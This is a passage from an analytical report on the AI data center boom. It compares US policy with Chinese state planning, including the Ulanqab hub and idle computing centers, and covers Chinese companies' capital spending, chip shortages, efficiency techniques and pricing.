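The argument that government steers construction rests on its effect on costs and expectations. Companies order so far ahead that they must guess what the rules will be when a site opens, so a president who promises quick permits makes a large order look safer. State officials have probably had even more influence. Speakers at an industry conference in November said Texas had been the easiest place to build until September, when Governor Abbott ordered a halt to permits. Developers complained that his office had stopped answering their emails. Lenders were already becoming more selective, and the risk of moratoria gave them another reason to be cautious. Federal controls on chip exports also affect supply by reducing the competition American buyers face from China.

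The argument that the government is following companies rests mostly on timing. In July 2024, a year before the Action Plan, Sundar Pichai told investors that underinvesting was a greater danger than overinvesting, and the Abilene data center was under construction before Trump took office. The companies also helped write the policy. Officials drew many of the plan's recommendations from more than 10,000 responses to a public request for ideas, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*. Mondaq's *Summary of Trump Administration's Release of AI Action Plan* attributes the initiative to technology leaders who wanted faster permits for data centers and power plants.

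Federal policy has most likely brought some construction forward by months. Companies asked for it, presumably because they expected to build faster with it. If it were driving the boom, spending should have jumped after July 2025 in a way the companies' own markets could not explain. But demand for cloud computing exceeded supply over the same period, and the federal discounts were small compared with the growth in spending. States have more power over where companies build and, if enough states restrict data centers at once, over how much they build in the United States.

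## What the Chinese state contributes and what it wants

China's central government decides which regions should host the largest data centers, state-owned companies supply power and network links, and local officials mostly compete for projects. In the US, states and towns can stop data centers that Washington wants built. CNN (2026) reported in October that developers in China don't face the public opposition that American developers do. The Chinese state can provide plenty of land and electricity, but builders need more help getting chips, which remain scarce.

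### From a national plan to a building site

A Chinese five-year plan is mainly a statement of priorities. The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026), which runs to 2030, says its purpose is to explain the state's strategic intentions, set the government's priorities and guide the conduct of companies and other organizations. One of those priorities is a nationwide computing network. In April 2026 the leadership made it one of the country's "six networks", alongside water, power grids, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026).

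Ministries then set numerical targets. On September 7, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued a plan for its sector with a target of 9,800 exaflops of AI computing power by 2030 (Xinhua's *China releases 5-year development plan for information, communications sector* (2026)). China had 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, up 177% in a year. That implies 789 exaflops in June 2025, which matches the 16-bit total officials gave at the time, so the government is almost certainly still counting 16-bit operations. On that basis, China had the equivalent of about 2.2 million Nvidia H100 chips in June 2026, and the 2030 target is equivalent to about 9.8 million. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce more than twice the target amount in 2026 alone.

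The required yearly growth from June 2026 to the end of 2030 is modest:

$$\left(\frac{9800}{2185}\right)^{1/4.5} \approx 1.40$$

The target implies growth of 40% a year, while the world's AI capacity has been more than tripling each year. At its recent pace, China would reach the target around the end of 2027. A government determined to overtake the United States would hardly set such a low target, though MIIT may have wanted a number it was sure to beat.

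Local governments also write their own plans. In June the city of Chongqing published goals for 2027 in its plan for an energy and computing hub: 100 exaflops of AI computing power that it can allocate across the network, 100 uses of AI in the local economy, and more than 10,000 companies buying computing power. It also wants companies to build clusters of 10,000 chips in Xinjiang, in the far west, to serve customers in Chongqing.

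Chongqing's goal of 100 uses is part of "AI+", a national initiative to bring AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. In an August 2025 guideline, the State Council set a goal of more than 70% adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. AI+ affects data center construction indirectly, because data centers gain paying customers if officials persuade hospitals and factories to use AI.

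Cities also offer money. Jiujiang, on the Yangtze, subsidizes computing, gives rebates on power bills and has set up an industrial fund of 2 billion yuan (about $295 million), more than half of it already invested, as Zhang and Xu (2026) reported in a newspaper on the national statistics bureau's website. At the Horinger campus's cost per gigawatt, the entire fund would pay for a data center of about 8 MW, so money on this scale can attract a project but can't pay for a large one.

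State-owned companies spend far more. The three telecom carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, build data centers and the network links between them. State Grid, which runs most of the country's power network, plans to invest up to 4 trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years, according to the IEA's *15th Five-Year Plan for Power Grid Development* (2026). Most of that will serve ordinary customers, but data centers benefit from power lines State Grid builds ahead of demand.

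### Eastern data, western computing

Most Chinese internet users live in the east, while much of the spare land, wind and sunshine is in the west. In May 2021 the government outlined a program to move computing toward the power supply, and it launched the program in 2022 as "Eastern data, western computing". Storage and model training can move west because they don't need instant responses, but work that does, such as guiding self-driving cars, stays near its users. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, compares the program to the schemes that moved water, electricity and gas across the country in the 2000s.

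The program has eight hub regions, some of them in the east, and ten clusters of data centers within them. Planners have paired western sites with eastern or southern cities, so Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia serves Beijing and Tianjin, and Guizhou serves Guangzhou. Wuhu, which is closer to the coast, is for inference. According to Tom's Hardware's *China is converting farmland into data centers*, Huawei and the three carriers are building a $37 billion project there to give quick answers to users in Shanghai, Hangzhou and Nanjing.

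Hub status brings a region investment and better network links, but it also comes with conditions. The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on research by BloombergNEF, lists strict targets for how fully data centers use their equipment, how efficiently they use energy and how much of it is clean. New data centers in the Inner Mongolia hub must get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources, or buy certificates to make up the difference. Around Shanghai, high power prices and limits on energy use are expected to hold back growth.

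*The Race to Power AI* (Pochelyntsev, 2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, puts the cost of building and running a data center in western China at 50% to 70% of the cost in the east. For an AI data center, that figure can't include the chips, and electricity is too small a share of the yearly cost to explain such a large saving. Companies building for AI probably go west more for the land, permission and large power connections they can get there than for the savings.

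The state has its own reason to send data centers west. On sunny and windy days the western regions generate more power than they can use, and data centers there can use the surplus without it having to be moved across the country. Huang Zhiqiang, a senior official in Inner Mongolia, told China Daily that the region wants to turn its wind and sun into electricity and then into computing power. The program is therefore partly an energy policy, and Beijing would have reasons to pursue it even without an American rival. Nationally, the clean energy goal is still far off. Pochelyntsev cites an International Energy Agency estimate that coal provides about 70% of the electricity Chinese data centers use.

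The state's effort to steer data centers to the north and northwest seems to be working. More than half of China's planned capacity is now there, and BloombergNEF expects the area to pass Beijing, Shanghai and the other established hubs by 2028.

### The 2 trillion yuan plan

On June 9, 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* described a draft plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centers over five years. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, was writing the plan with other departments. Bloomberg's sources, unnamed people familiar with the draft, warned that it was at an early stage and could change.

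The draft aimed to join the country's scattered data centers into one network by 2028. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centers and make sure they were connected. At least 80% of the technology, including AI chips, would come from Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, leaving little room for Nvidia and AMD. Most of the money would come from government bonds, some with terms of more than ten years, and state investment funds, supplemented by bank loans and private capital. The total left out spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. With the work of connecting the network to the power grid included, the total could reach at least 5 trillion yuan.

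*China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), by the research firm Trivium China, traces the figure to January 2025, when three government bodies issued guidelines on data infrastructure and officials projected that the work would bring about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. If Bloomberg's sources were repeating that projection, the figure is a forecast of total public and private investment, not a sum the state has decided to spend. But the sources described bond funding and left out private companies, which doesn't fit such a forecast. The match may be a coincidence, or officials may have reused a familiar number for a new plan.

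The government spent 24.7 billion yuan on data center procurement in 2024, about ten times the 2023 figure, according to Reuters data relayed by Developing Telecoms. The draft's 2 trillion yuan would average 400 billion yuan a year, 16 times the 2024 amount. Much of the difference is probably spending by the carriers, which procurement records may not capture.

Two official announcements have followed. On July 31 the NDRC said it expected 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, and its spokesperson said such projects rely mainly on company investment (Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026)). In its September plan, MIIT set a target of 3.8 trillion yuan for information infrastructure over the same period. Xinhua's reports mention neither the 80% rule nor the bond funding, so those parts of the draft remain unconfirmed.

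CNN's October report describes a $560 billion plan to expand information infrastructure, which is almost certainly MIIT's 3.8 trillion yuan plan. At the exchange rate Xinhua used for another figure in that plan (4.1 trillion yuan, or $604.8 billion), 3.8 trillion yuan comes to $560 billion. *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (Ma, 2026) gives $566 billion, using a slightly different rate. CNN's figure is larger than Bloomberg's June figure because it also covers telecom networks and isn't limited to state spending, not because Beijing has nearly doubled its data center plan.

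| Source of the figure | Amount over five years | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Draft reported by Bloomberg, June 2026 | 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) | Data centers, mostly run by state companies; private companies' own spending excluded |
| The same draft with the power grid | at least 5 trillion yuan (about $740 billion) | The above, plus links to the grid |
| NDRC, July 2026 | 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) | New direct investment in computing networks, mainly by companies |
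| MIIT, September 2026 | 3.8 trillion yuan ($560 billion) | Information infrastructure, including telecom networks |

The totals overlap, so adding them up would count some projects more than once. The two agencies must also be counting differently, because MIIT's total for information infrastructure is smaller than the NDRC's for computing networks, which sounds like a narrower category. "Companies" in the NDRC's statement includes state-owned ones. If Bloomberg's 2 trillion yuan is part of the NDRC's 4 trillion, the state and its carriers would be responsible for about half of the investment, but no official has said that it is.

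None of these sums is large by American standards. The draft's $295 billion works out to $59 billion a year, an amount that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent in less than four weeks of the third quarter. At Horinger's cost per gigawatt, the full $295 billion would pay for less than 8 GW of AI capacity. That capacity would need about five million chips of the kind used at Horinger, more than three years of Huawei's current output, so the draft budget is about as large as the chip supply allows.

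### Ulanqab

Ulanqab, a city of fewer than two million people about 350 kilometers northwest of Beijing, used to call itself the potato capital. CNN reported in October that developers planned nearly 90 data centers there, for companies including Huawei and the video app Kuaishou. Counts vary by date and source. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) gives 84 projects at the end of 2025, worth more than 500 billion yuan ($74 billion). By late October the total had reached 109 signed projects worth more than 700 billion yuan, according to Zhang's *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging* (Global Times, 2026).

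Cold air cools Ulanqab's servers for nearly ten months of the year. Electricity costs as little as 0.35 yuan (5.2 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, and signals reach Beijing in less than five milliseconds, so the city can handle inference as well as training (Xinhua's *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026)). Local promoters sometimes exaggerate the savings. Chen, in *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub*, quotes a claim that running data centers in Ulanqab saves 5 billion yuan a year on electricity compared with running data centers of the same scale in other cities. All the city's data centers together used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026. To save 5 billion yuan a year at that rate, electricity would have to be about 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour cheaper there than elsewhere, which seems implausibly large.

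Signed projects are also a poor guide to what gets built. The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* relays a Xinhua report that Inner Mongolia signed 12 computing projects worth 186 billion yuan at a conference in August. Global Times credited two cities in the region, Hohhot and Ulanqab, with 13 projects worth 136 billion yuan at what seems to be the same event. Two cities can't have signed more projects than the whole region, so at least one of the counts is unreliable.

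Electricity use is harder to exaggerate. Four billion kilowatt-hours in six months is an average draw of about 0.9 GW, and Caixin Global reports that consumption rose 85% in a year. Satellite images also suggest fast growth from a small base. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that one campus in the city holds 123,000 H100-equivalents, about 50% more than Horinger. The data center company VNET built the campus, and ByteDance possibly uses it. Epoch AI expects it to have 388,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2027, about a quarter of what Colossus 2 already has.

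That expansion depends on chips that local officials can't provide. If VNET's customer keeps using Huawei's Ascend 910C, it will need roughly 350,000 more of them, nearly a quarter of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. Zhang reports that Ulanqab has built 720,000 server racks and is running 460,000. Some of the other 260,000 are probably new and not yet equipped, and some may not have customers yet.

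Companies are still willing to commit. Envision, a Chinese wind turbine maker, is building what it says will be one of the world's largest data centers there, with its own wind power and batteries. It told CNN that customers had booked the whole first phase. For now, construction workers and the people who feed them also benefit. A woman who sells chicken and tofu beside the building sites told Bloomberg that hundreds of workers came by every day.

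### Idle computing centers

Ulanqab is building after a wasteful data center boom elsewhere in China. When ChatGPT set off a rush into AI, the central government encouraged local officials to approve data centers quickly. Developers announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024 and finished at least 150 by the end of 2024, according to MIT Technology Review figures repeated in TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*. Chinese publications reported that up to 80% of the new capacity was idle.

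Warnings had begun by October 2024, when The Star's *China sees glut of AI data centres* (2024) attributed the glut to weak demand and mismatched GPUs. It also cited a government research center's finding that privately held servers used less than 5% of their processing capacity, but that figure is for general-purpose processors, so it is weak evidence about AI chips. In July 2025 Reuters reported that many data centers were running at 20% to 30% of capacity. This agrees with the claim that 80% of new capacity was idle, but both figures may come from the same few people in the industry, and nobody seems to have measured use across the country.

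Computing at a center running at 25% of capacity costs almost three times as much per useful hour as at the 71% average load in Epoch AI's model, because the center's costs are spread over less work. Developers or officials scrapped more than 100 projects in the 18 months to mid-2025, compared with 11 in all of 2023, according to Reuters figures cited in Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*. Developing Telecoms places all of these cancellations in 2024. The government had licensed at least 7,000 data centers since 2022, so a hundred cancellations is a small share, and the bigger problem was probably centers that opened and found few customers.

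Some data centers went unrented because they were too far from users for inference. Others had chips that were poorly suited to training. A local government could report a large number of exaflops by buying whatever accelerators it could find, but a developer training a model needs thousands of matching chips with fast links between them and software its engineers know. Officials had a reason to build anyway, because a new data center counted as investment in their district whether or not anyone rented it.

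Beijing responded by making new projects harder to start and trying to sell existing capacity. By July 2025 the NDRC was assessing data centers across the country, and MIIT was working with the three carriers on a state-run cloud service for surplus computing power (Reuters, via Malay Mail, 2025). In August the NDRC warned against disorderly competition in AI (Fortune, *China warns against disorderly competition*, 2025). Large projects now need national approval before construction starts, according to BloombergNEF.

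In its action plan for connecting computing power, MIIT says it wants common technical standards and labels by the end of 2026, so that buyers can compare computing power across centers. By 2028 it wants nearly all public computing power in the country on the same system. A national platform now has more than 200 suppliers and 10,000 business customers. Links between regions have also become cheaper. One executive told China Securities Journal in June that a yearly rental that could once exceed a million yuan had fallen to 200,000 to 300,000.

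Pooling works best for jobs that can be split up and run anywhere, such as answering millions of separate questions. It works badly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. It also can't make old chips fast or give them good software. A vice president of Sugon, the company behind a large computing center in Zhengzhou, said that pooling had raised use of the network's resources from under 50% to full capacity (*织就算力一张网*, 2026). He has an interest in saying so, and rising demand for AI may explain as much of the improvement as the network does.

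Official token counts show that demand has grown since the first warnings. Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told China Securities Journal in June that the company had never had quite enough computing power and that the shortage was limiting its use of AI. Tencent missed its spending target in 2025 because it couldn't buy enough chips.

The idle centers may still be idle despite Tencent's shortage, because Tencent wants modern chips in large clusters and has little use for a provincial center with a few hundred old ones. In April 2026 CAICT still listed mismatched supply and demand as a growing constraint on the industry. The head of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has warned that the current rush to build could leave more capacity idle because companies have not fully thought through how they will use it (Tom's Hardware's *China's top chipmaker warns*). His warning is more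 believable because it runs against the interests of his company, which profits from the construction.

### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Chinese officials are spreading data centers across eight hubs and connecting platforms in 31 provinces and regions, so that hospitals and small manufacturers can rent computing power. This fits Yi-Ling Liu's finding that Beijing has not centralized compute. If China's leaders thought that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest, they would do best to take almost the opposite approach, putting the country's scarce good chips in one or two places and giving them to the strongest lab.

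Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close and considered current methods a promising but probably inadequate route to it. They found no sign of a Manhattan Project for AGI. Top leaders had not made it a national target, and it was unclear whether they even wanted it. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, Beijing hopes that wide use of AI will help the economy move away from cheap exports.

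Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also want the two countries to cooperate on AI safety, which gives them a reason to stress the less threatening reading. They wrote before the 2026 plans. The new five-year plan mentions general AI, and the draft that Bloomberg reported would give the state much more money and control. Bloomberg's reporters described the draft as supporting an ambition to surpass the United States. In May, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang toured data centers in three regions and called for faster progress on Chinese hardware and software, which he wanted to make "easy to use" and not merely "usable" (Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026)).

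The mention of general AI is weak evidence that China is racing to build AGI. The Chinese term can mean AGI in the American sense, but officials also use it for general-purpose models like the ones already on sale. The mention is also one item in a 62-chapter plan that covers housing and pensions. The spending is inconclusive too. A country racing to build AGI would probably spend more than $59 billion a year, but a chip shortage could limit its budget whatever its leaders wanted. Ding's remarks are consistent with a government that fears losing access to American technology, which it would fear even if AGI were impossible.

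In a joint report, two American organizations, Strider Technologies and the Special Competitive Studies Project, described a Chinese state campaign to dominate AI worldwide and tied Chinese data centers to military aims. Strider's chief executive, Greg Levesque, said the Chinese "view this as an existential race", according to George Washington University. Both organizations have reasons to stress the threat. Strider sells intelligence about foreign states to companies and governments, and Eric Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project after his national commission closed. Still, the five-year plan lends some support to their claim about military aims. One of its 18 parts is about defense and includes a chapter on the "integrated national strategic system", officials' term for combining civilian and military resources.

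China's military use of AI shows that it competes with the United States, but an army can want AI for drones, logistics and intelligence without expecting AGI. The Pentagon wants access to commercial data centers for similar reasons. Chinese state media also describe AI development as a race. In September, Global Times asked which country had a ticket to "the finals of the AI race", but its argument was about cheap electricity and inference. These would help China sell AI services but do little to determine who builds AGI first.

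Chinese AI companies have goals separate from the state's. CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* (2026) describes these companies as racing to catch up with American rivals and hoping to overtake them. Some founders have said they want to build AGI, and their companies can use state-supported land and power to try. Beijing may therefore be helping companies race toward AGI without having chosen to join that race itself.

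A secret state project is possible, but it would be hard to supply with chips. The largest Chinese campuses that Epoch AI has found have around 100,000 H100-equivalents each, and a project big enough to compete with American labs would need several times that. Huawei already can't make enough chips for its known customers, and those customers would notice if the state took several hundred thousand. Centralization could become easier once the state carriers run most of a national network built with state money. Beijing could then reserve their best clusters for one developer much faster than it could today, even if officials are building the network for hospitals and factories.

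## How Chinese companies compete with one another

In September 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was considering raising its capital spending for the year to $70 billion, according to 凤凰网's *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款* (2026). That is more than the $59 billion a year in the draft state plan for data centers that Bloomberg described in June. The comparison is loose because ByteDance also builds abroad and Beijing has not confirmed the draft. But private companies pay for a large part of China's AI capacity, and they would have commercial reasons to build even without a state plan.

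### The three biggest spenders

Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, has raised its spending fastest. 东方财富网's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026) puts its third-quarter capital spending at 81.4 billion yuan ($12.1 billion), up from 13 billion a year earlier. The total for the first nine months was 166.2 billion yuan. The sixfold jump probably overstates the growth in Tencent's computing power, because the company started from a low base after its chip shortage in 2025 and paid for a lot of equipment in advance in 2026. Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, expects cash spending to stay near its peak through 2027 and then fall (Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026)).

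Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, spent 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in the same quarter, 60% more than a year earlier, and 67.8 billion in the quarter before. Its spending in those two quarters equals nearly a third of the more than 380 billion yuan it promised in 2025 to spend on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. BNN Bloomberg's *Alibaba profit falls 75% after ramping up AI infrastructure spending* (2026) covers the earlier quarter. In the later one, Alibaba's free cash flow was minus 34.5 billion yuan, according to 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026). In August the company sold HK$80 billion of new shares to help pay for AI.

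ByteDance is privately held and does not publish accounts, so its figures come from people who have seen them. By May it had raised its 2026 budget by at least 25%, apparently to about 200 billion yuan ($30 billion), according to *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026). The September figure would more than double that. ByteDance could hardly have built so much more in the remaining four months of the year, so part of the increase would presumably have gone on advance payments. The company arranged a $29.6 billion bank loan in September. Its first-half profit had fallen to $20 billion although revenue grew about 30%, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*.

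Also in September, ByteDance planned 5 to 6 GW of new data centers in Ulanqab, for delivery by early 2028. 虎嗅网's *张一鸣2800亿重仓* (2026) uses a brokerage's estimate of 160 billion yuan per gigawatt to value the project at 800 to 960 billion yuan ($119 billion to $143 billion). That is $24 billion per gigawatt, well below the $38 billion at Huawei's Horinger campus, so the brokerage may have left out some of the chips. At Horinger's power use per chip, the site would need 3.3 to 4 million Huawei Ascend 910Cs, at least two years of Huawei's current output. ByteDance may have the buildings ready by 2028, but it is unlikely to fill them by then with Chinese chips alone.

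The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that ByteDance uses about a fifth of China's data center capacity of more than 24 GW (ServerNews, *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР*, 2026). The company leases most of this capacity from other operators, so its capital spending understates how much construction it causes.

Chinese companies' spending is still small by American standards. Alibaba and Tencent together spent just under $20 billion in the third quarter, less than a tenth of what the four American hyperscalers spent.

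### Customers, users and developers

| Company | Latest spending or funding | Main contest |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter | WeChat users, office software |
| Alibaba | 50.5 billion yuan in the third quarter | Cloud customers |
| ByteDance | Considering $70 billion for 2026 | App users, business customers |
| DeepSeek | More than $7 billion raised in June, nearly $16 billion in October | Developers and researchers |
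| Zhipu | $5 billion sale of shares and convertible bonds, launched by September | Companies that run models on their own machines |

Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 53% in the third quarter, to 61 billion yuan, and the division's adjusted profit more than doubled, to 8.8 billion yuan. Its margin rose to 14.5%, from about 10% a year earlier. As at Amazon's cloud business, the rising margin suggests that customers want more compute than the company has.

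Alibaba does much worse with apps. The part of the company that develops its Qwen models and the Qwen app lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion. Alibaba attributed the loss to investment in AI and the rising cost of inference for the app. Its cloud business looks like the boom version of the two-builder game, in which both companies gain by building. Competition for app users looks more like the trap version, with each company giving away costly answers because its rivals do.

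Tencent and ByteDance compete for the same users. Tencent wants to offer Xiaowei, an assistant inside WeChat, to all 1.4 billion people who use the app, and about 30 million already use Xiaowei every day. Figures in *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力* (郑, 2026) imply that Tencent's third-quarter operating profit would have been about 15 billion yuan higher without AI products. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 100 million daily users, and the company recently combined it with its office software and cloud unit to win more business customers.

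The smaller labs have found different but overlapping markets. Graylin writes that Zhipu (also called Z.ai) gets more than 60% of its revenue from installing models on customers' machines, while MiniMax gets about 70% from selling access to its models abroad. Moonshot AI competes with the others through its Kimi chatbot and models for AI agents. 凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026) reports that Zhipu was raising $5 billion.

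DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, when it closed a round of more than $7 billion. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in a controlling share himself, and Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the largest outside backers, according to Dina's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (2026). In October it raised nearly $16 billion more. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) values the company at about $92 billion after that round.

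In 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his problem was chips, not money. Chips are still scarce, but DeepSeek now evidently wants money too. It is investing in its own data center in Ulanqab. In May, Liang repeatedly told investors that he remained committed to AGI (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*).

Tencent is thus funding a lab whose models compete with its own, as Amazon and Alphabet have done with Anthropic.

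### Doing more with each chip

If ByteDance gets another 100,000 Ascend chips this year, Alibaba and Tencent will probably get fewer, however much they offer to pay. Companies therefore look for ways to get more out of the chips they have. The number of tokens a company can process per second is roughly

$$T = \frac{N \cdot c \cdot u}{f}$$

where *N* and *c* are again the number of chips and the performance of each, *u* is the share of that performance that the software achieves, and *f* is the number of operations each token takes. A company that can't raise *N* or *c* can still raise *u* or lower *f*.

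Chinese labs have lowered *f* mainly with a design called mixture of experts. A language model consists of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, arranged in layers. An ordinary model uses all its parameters to process each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, developers split most layers into many blocks, called experts, and add a small router that picks a few experts to process each token. The router learns its choices during training, and the experts rarely match subjects a person would recognize, such as law or chemistry.

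DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion to process each token. A model needs about two operations per parameter it uses, so *f*, the number of operations per token, is about 74 billion. A model of the same size that used all its parameters would need 1.3 trillion, 18 times as many. It would probably also be somewhat better, so V3 saves less computation than this compared with a model of equal quality.

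The design reduces computation much more than it reduces memory use. The router may pick any expert next, so all 671 billion parameters have to be in the chips' memory. At one byte each, they take up more memory than eight Nvidia H100s have. This matters in China because Huawei is shortest of high-bandwidth memory. Labs therefore also store parameters less precisely, a technique called quantization. Cutting each parameter from eight bits to four halves the memory they need but sometimes reduces the model's quality.

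*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), which a Brookings Institution researcher prepared for a House committee, describes several ways Chinese labs make their models more efficient. Alibaba and Moonshot have pushed four-bit models. DeepSeek developed a way for a model to consult only part of a long text at each step, and Zhipu adopted it. Chan thinks Chinese labs put more of their research into efficiency than American labs do because they have to. But American labs use many of the same methods, and a rival with ten times the chips can also use a mixture of experts. Efficiency therefore helps Chinese companies compete with one another more reliably than it helps them close the gap with the United States.

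Another shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on other models' outputs. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not do this, even if its models temporarily fell behind three Chinese rivals, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. Yicai reported in August that ByteDance had also set up technical checks to stop its researchers from using distillation. The chief executive, Liang Rubo, denied that the policy was a response to outside pressure and said the company wanted to build up its own skills.

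### Low prices and open models

Chinese developers have spent years cutting prices, even though a shortage normally raises them. In May 2024 DeepSeek priced its V2 model so low that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent cut their own prices within weeks. Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97%. According to Graylin, the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year in 2026 cost about a tenth as much to use as leading American ones.

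Efficiency explains some of this, because a token that takes fewer operations is cheaper to produce. Open models push prices down further. When a lab publishes a model's parameters, any cloud company can run the model and sell access to it, so the lab can't charge much more than the cost of running it. Labs publish their models anyway because they hope to gain in other ways. Graylin writes that Alibaba released Qwen openly to attract cloud customers, while DeepSeek released its models to attract researchers and MiniMax did so to attract developers. A lab that is short of compute also benefits when others run its model on their own chips.

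Chan contrasts this with American labs, which mostly sell access to closed models and earn far more from them. Low prices may therefore make it harder for smaller Chinese labs to pay for their next models. Alibaba has debated whether to keep giving away its best models.

### Chips from abroad and at home

Chinese companies can also rent or build data centers in countries where they have better access to Nvidia's chips. That became harder after November 16, when the United States announced new export rules. Two days later, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that Chinese companies now had less access to advanced compute abroad, whether rented or built. He called the restrictions "unfortunate" and said Tencent's next model would take longer to train (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). He was less worried about inference because Tencent's models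 were efficient enough to run on Chinese chips.

Alibaba has gone furthest in designing its own chips. Its chip unit, T-Head, presented the Zhenwu V900 in September and plans to start selling it in early 2027. Caixin reported in November that Alibaba expected T-Head to supply most of its new AI compute after 2027. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said that "domestic computing power is developing faster than we expected" (Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026)).

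Companies that design chips need factories to make them. Chan considers advanced manufacturing China's main bottleneck, because its chipmakers can't buy the best lithography machines and must use older ones that produce more defective chips. They hope to increase advanced production fivefold within one to two years. Until they do, Alibaba's T-Head will compete for factory space with Huawei and with the chip designer Cambricon, which plans to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026. T-Head's designs may therefore win Alibaba a larger share of China's chips without adding many to the total.

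Still, Chinese designers have gained a lot of market share at home. They had 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, according to figures Chan cites, and Huawei made about half of those sales. Nvidia had held at least 90% before 2023. DeepSeek has been adapting its models to Chinese chips, and in early December it said that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode. V4.1 Flash is a small, efficient model, and running it is easier for Huawei's chips than training a leading model.

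### What executives say about falling behind

Chinese executives justify their spending much as American ones do. Wu has said that a cloud company has to invest before it can grow, and that money spent on AI compute comes back within three years. He does not expect Alibaba's cash flow to turn positive until the second half of 2028. On November 16 Tencent published an article calling embracing AI a matter of life and death and warning that companies that did not invest would be overtaken.

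Alibaba's leaders have been less consistent about the risk of building too much. The company announced a 380 billion yuan investment plan in February 2025. The next month its chairman, Joe Tsai, told a conference in Hong Kong that he was starting to see a bubble in data centers, particularly in the United States, where companies were building without customers in sight. That November, Wu told analysts that he did not see much risk of an AI bubble in the next three years.

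The supply of chips has since made Alibaba more cautious. After the November rules, Wu said cloud revenue might grow 30% to 45% next year, and that the company might lower its long-term targets for computing power, including one of more than 20 GW of data centers worldwide by 2032. Investors were already unhappy. 凤凰网 calculated that Alibaba's shares had lost about 43% since the start of the year, so the company would have to issue about 75% more shares than in January to raise the same amount of money.

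In August, ByteDance's leaders told staff that overseas rivals had widened their lead in large models, according to Caixin. In November, Zhang said that ByteDance could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but would not catch up with the leading technology until 2029 or 2030 at the earliest (Yicai). He named a shortage of training data, rather than chips, as the most urgent problem.

Employees relayed these remarks to the press, and Zhang may have made them to motivate his staff. But he compared ByteDance with two companies, not with the United States. ByteDance earns more than 30% of its revenue abroad, so it would have reason to worry about OpenAI even if the US and Chinese governments were on good terms.

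### How independent the companies are

Anthropic regards Chinese AI companies as subject to state control. In September 2025 it stopped selling to majority Chinese-owned businesses anywhere in the world, saying that Chinese law can force companies to share data and help the intelligence services. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, but its description of the law is accurate.

Graylin thinks it is a mistake to treat Chinese labs as one state-directed bloc. He says they compete with each other "just to survive", and that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. He accepts that the state can direct companies when it sees a critical national interest. Graylin has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China and wants narrower export controls, so he too has a stake in the question.

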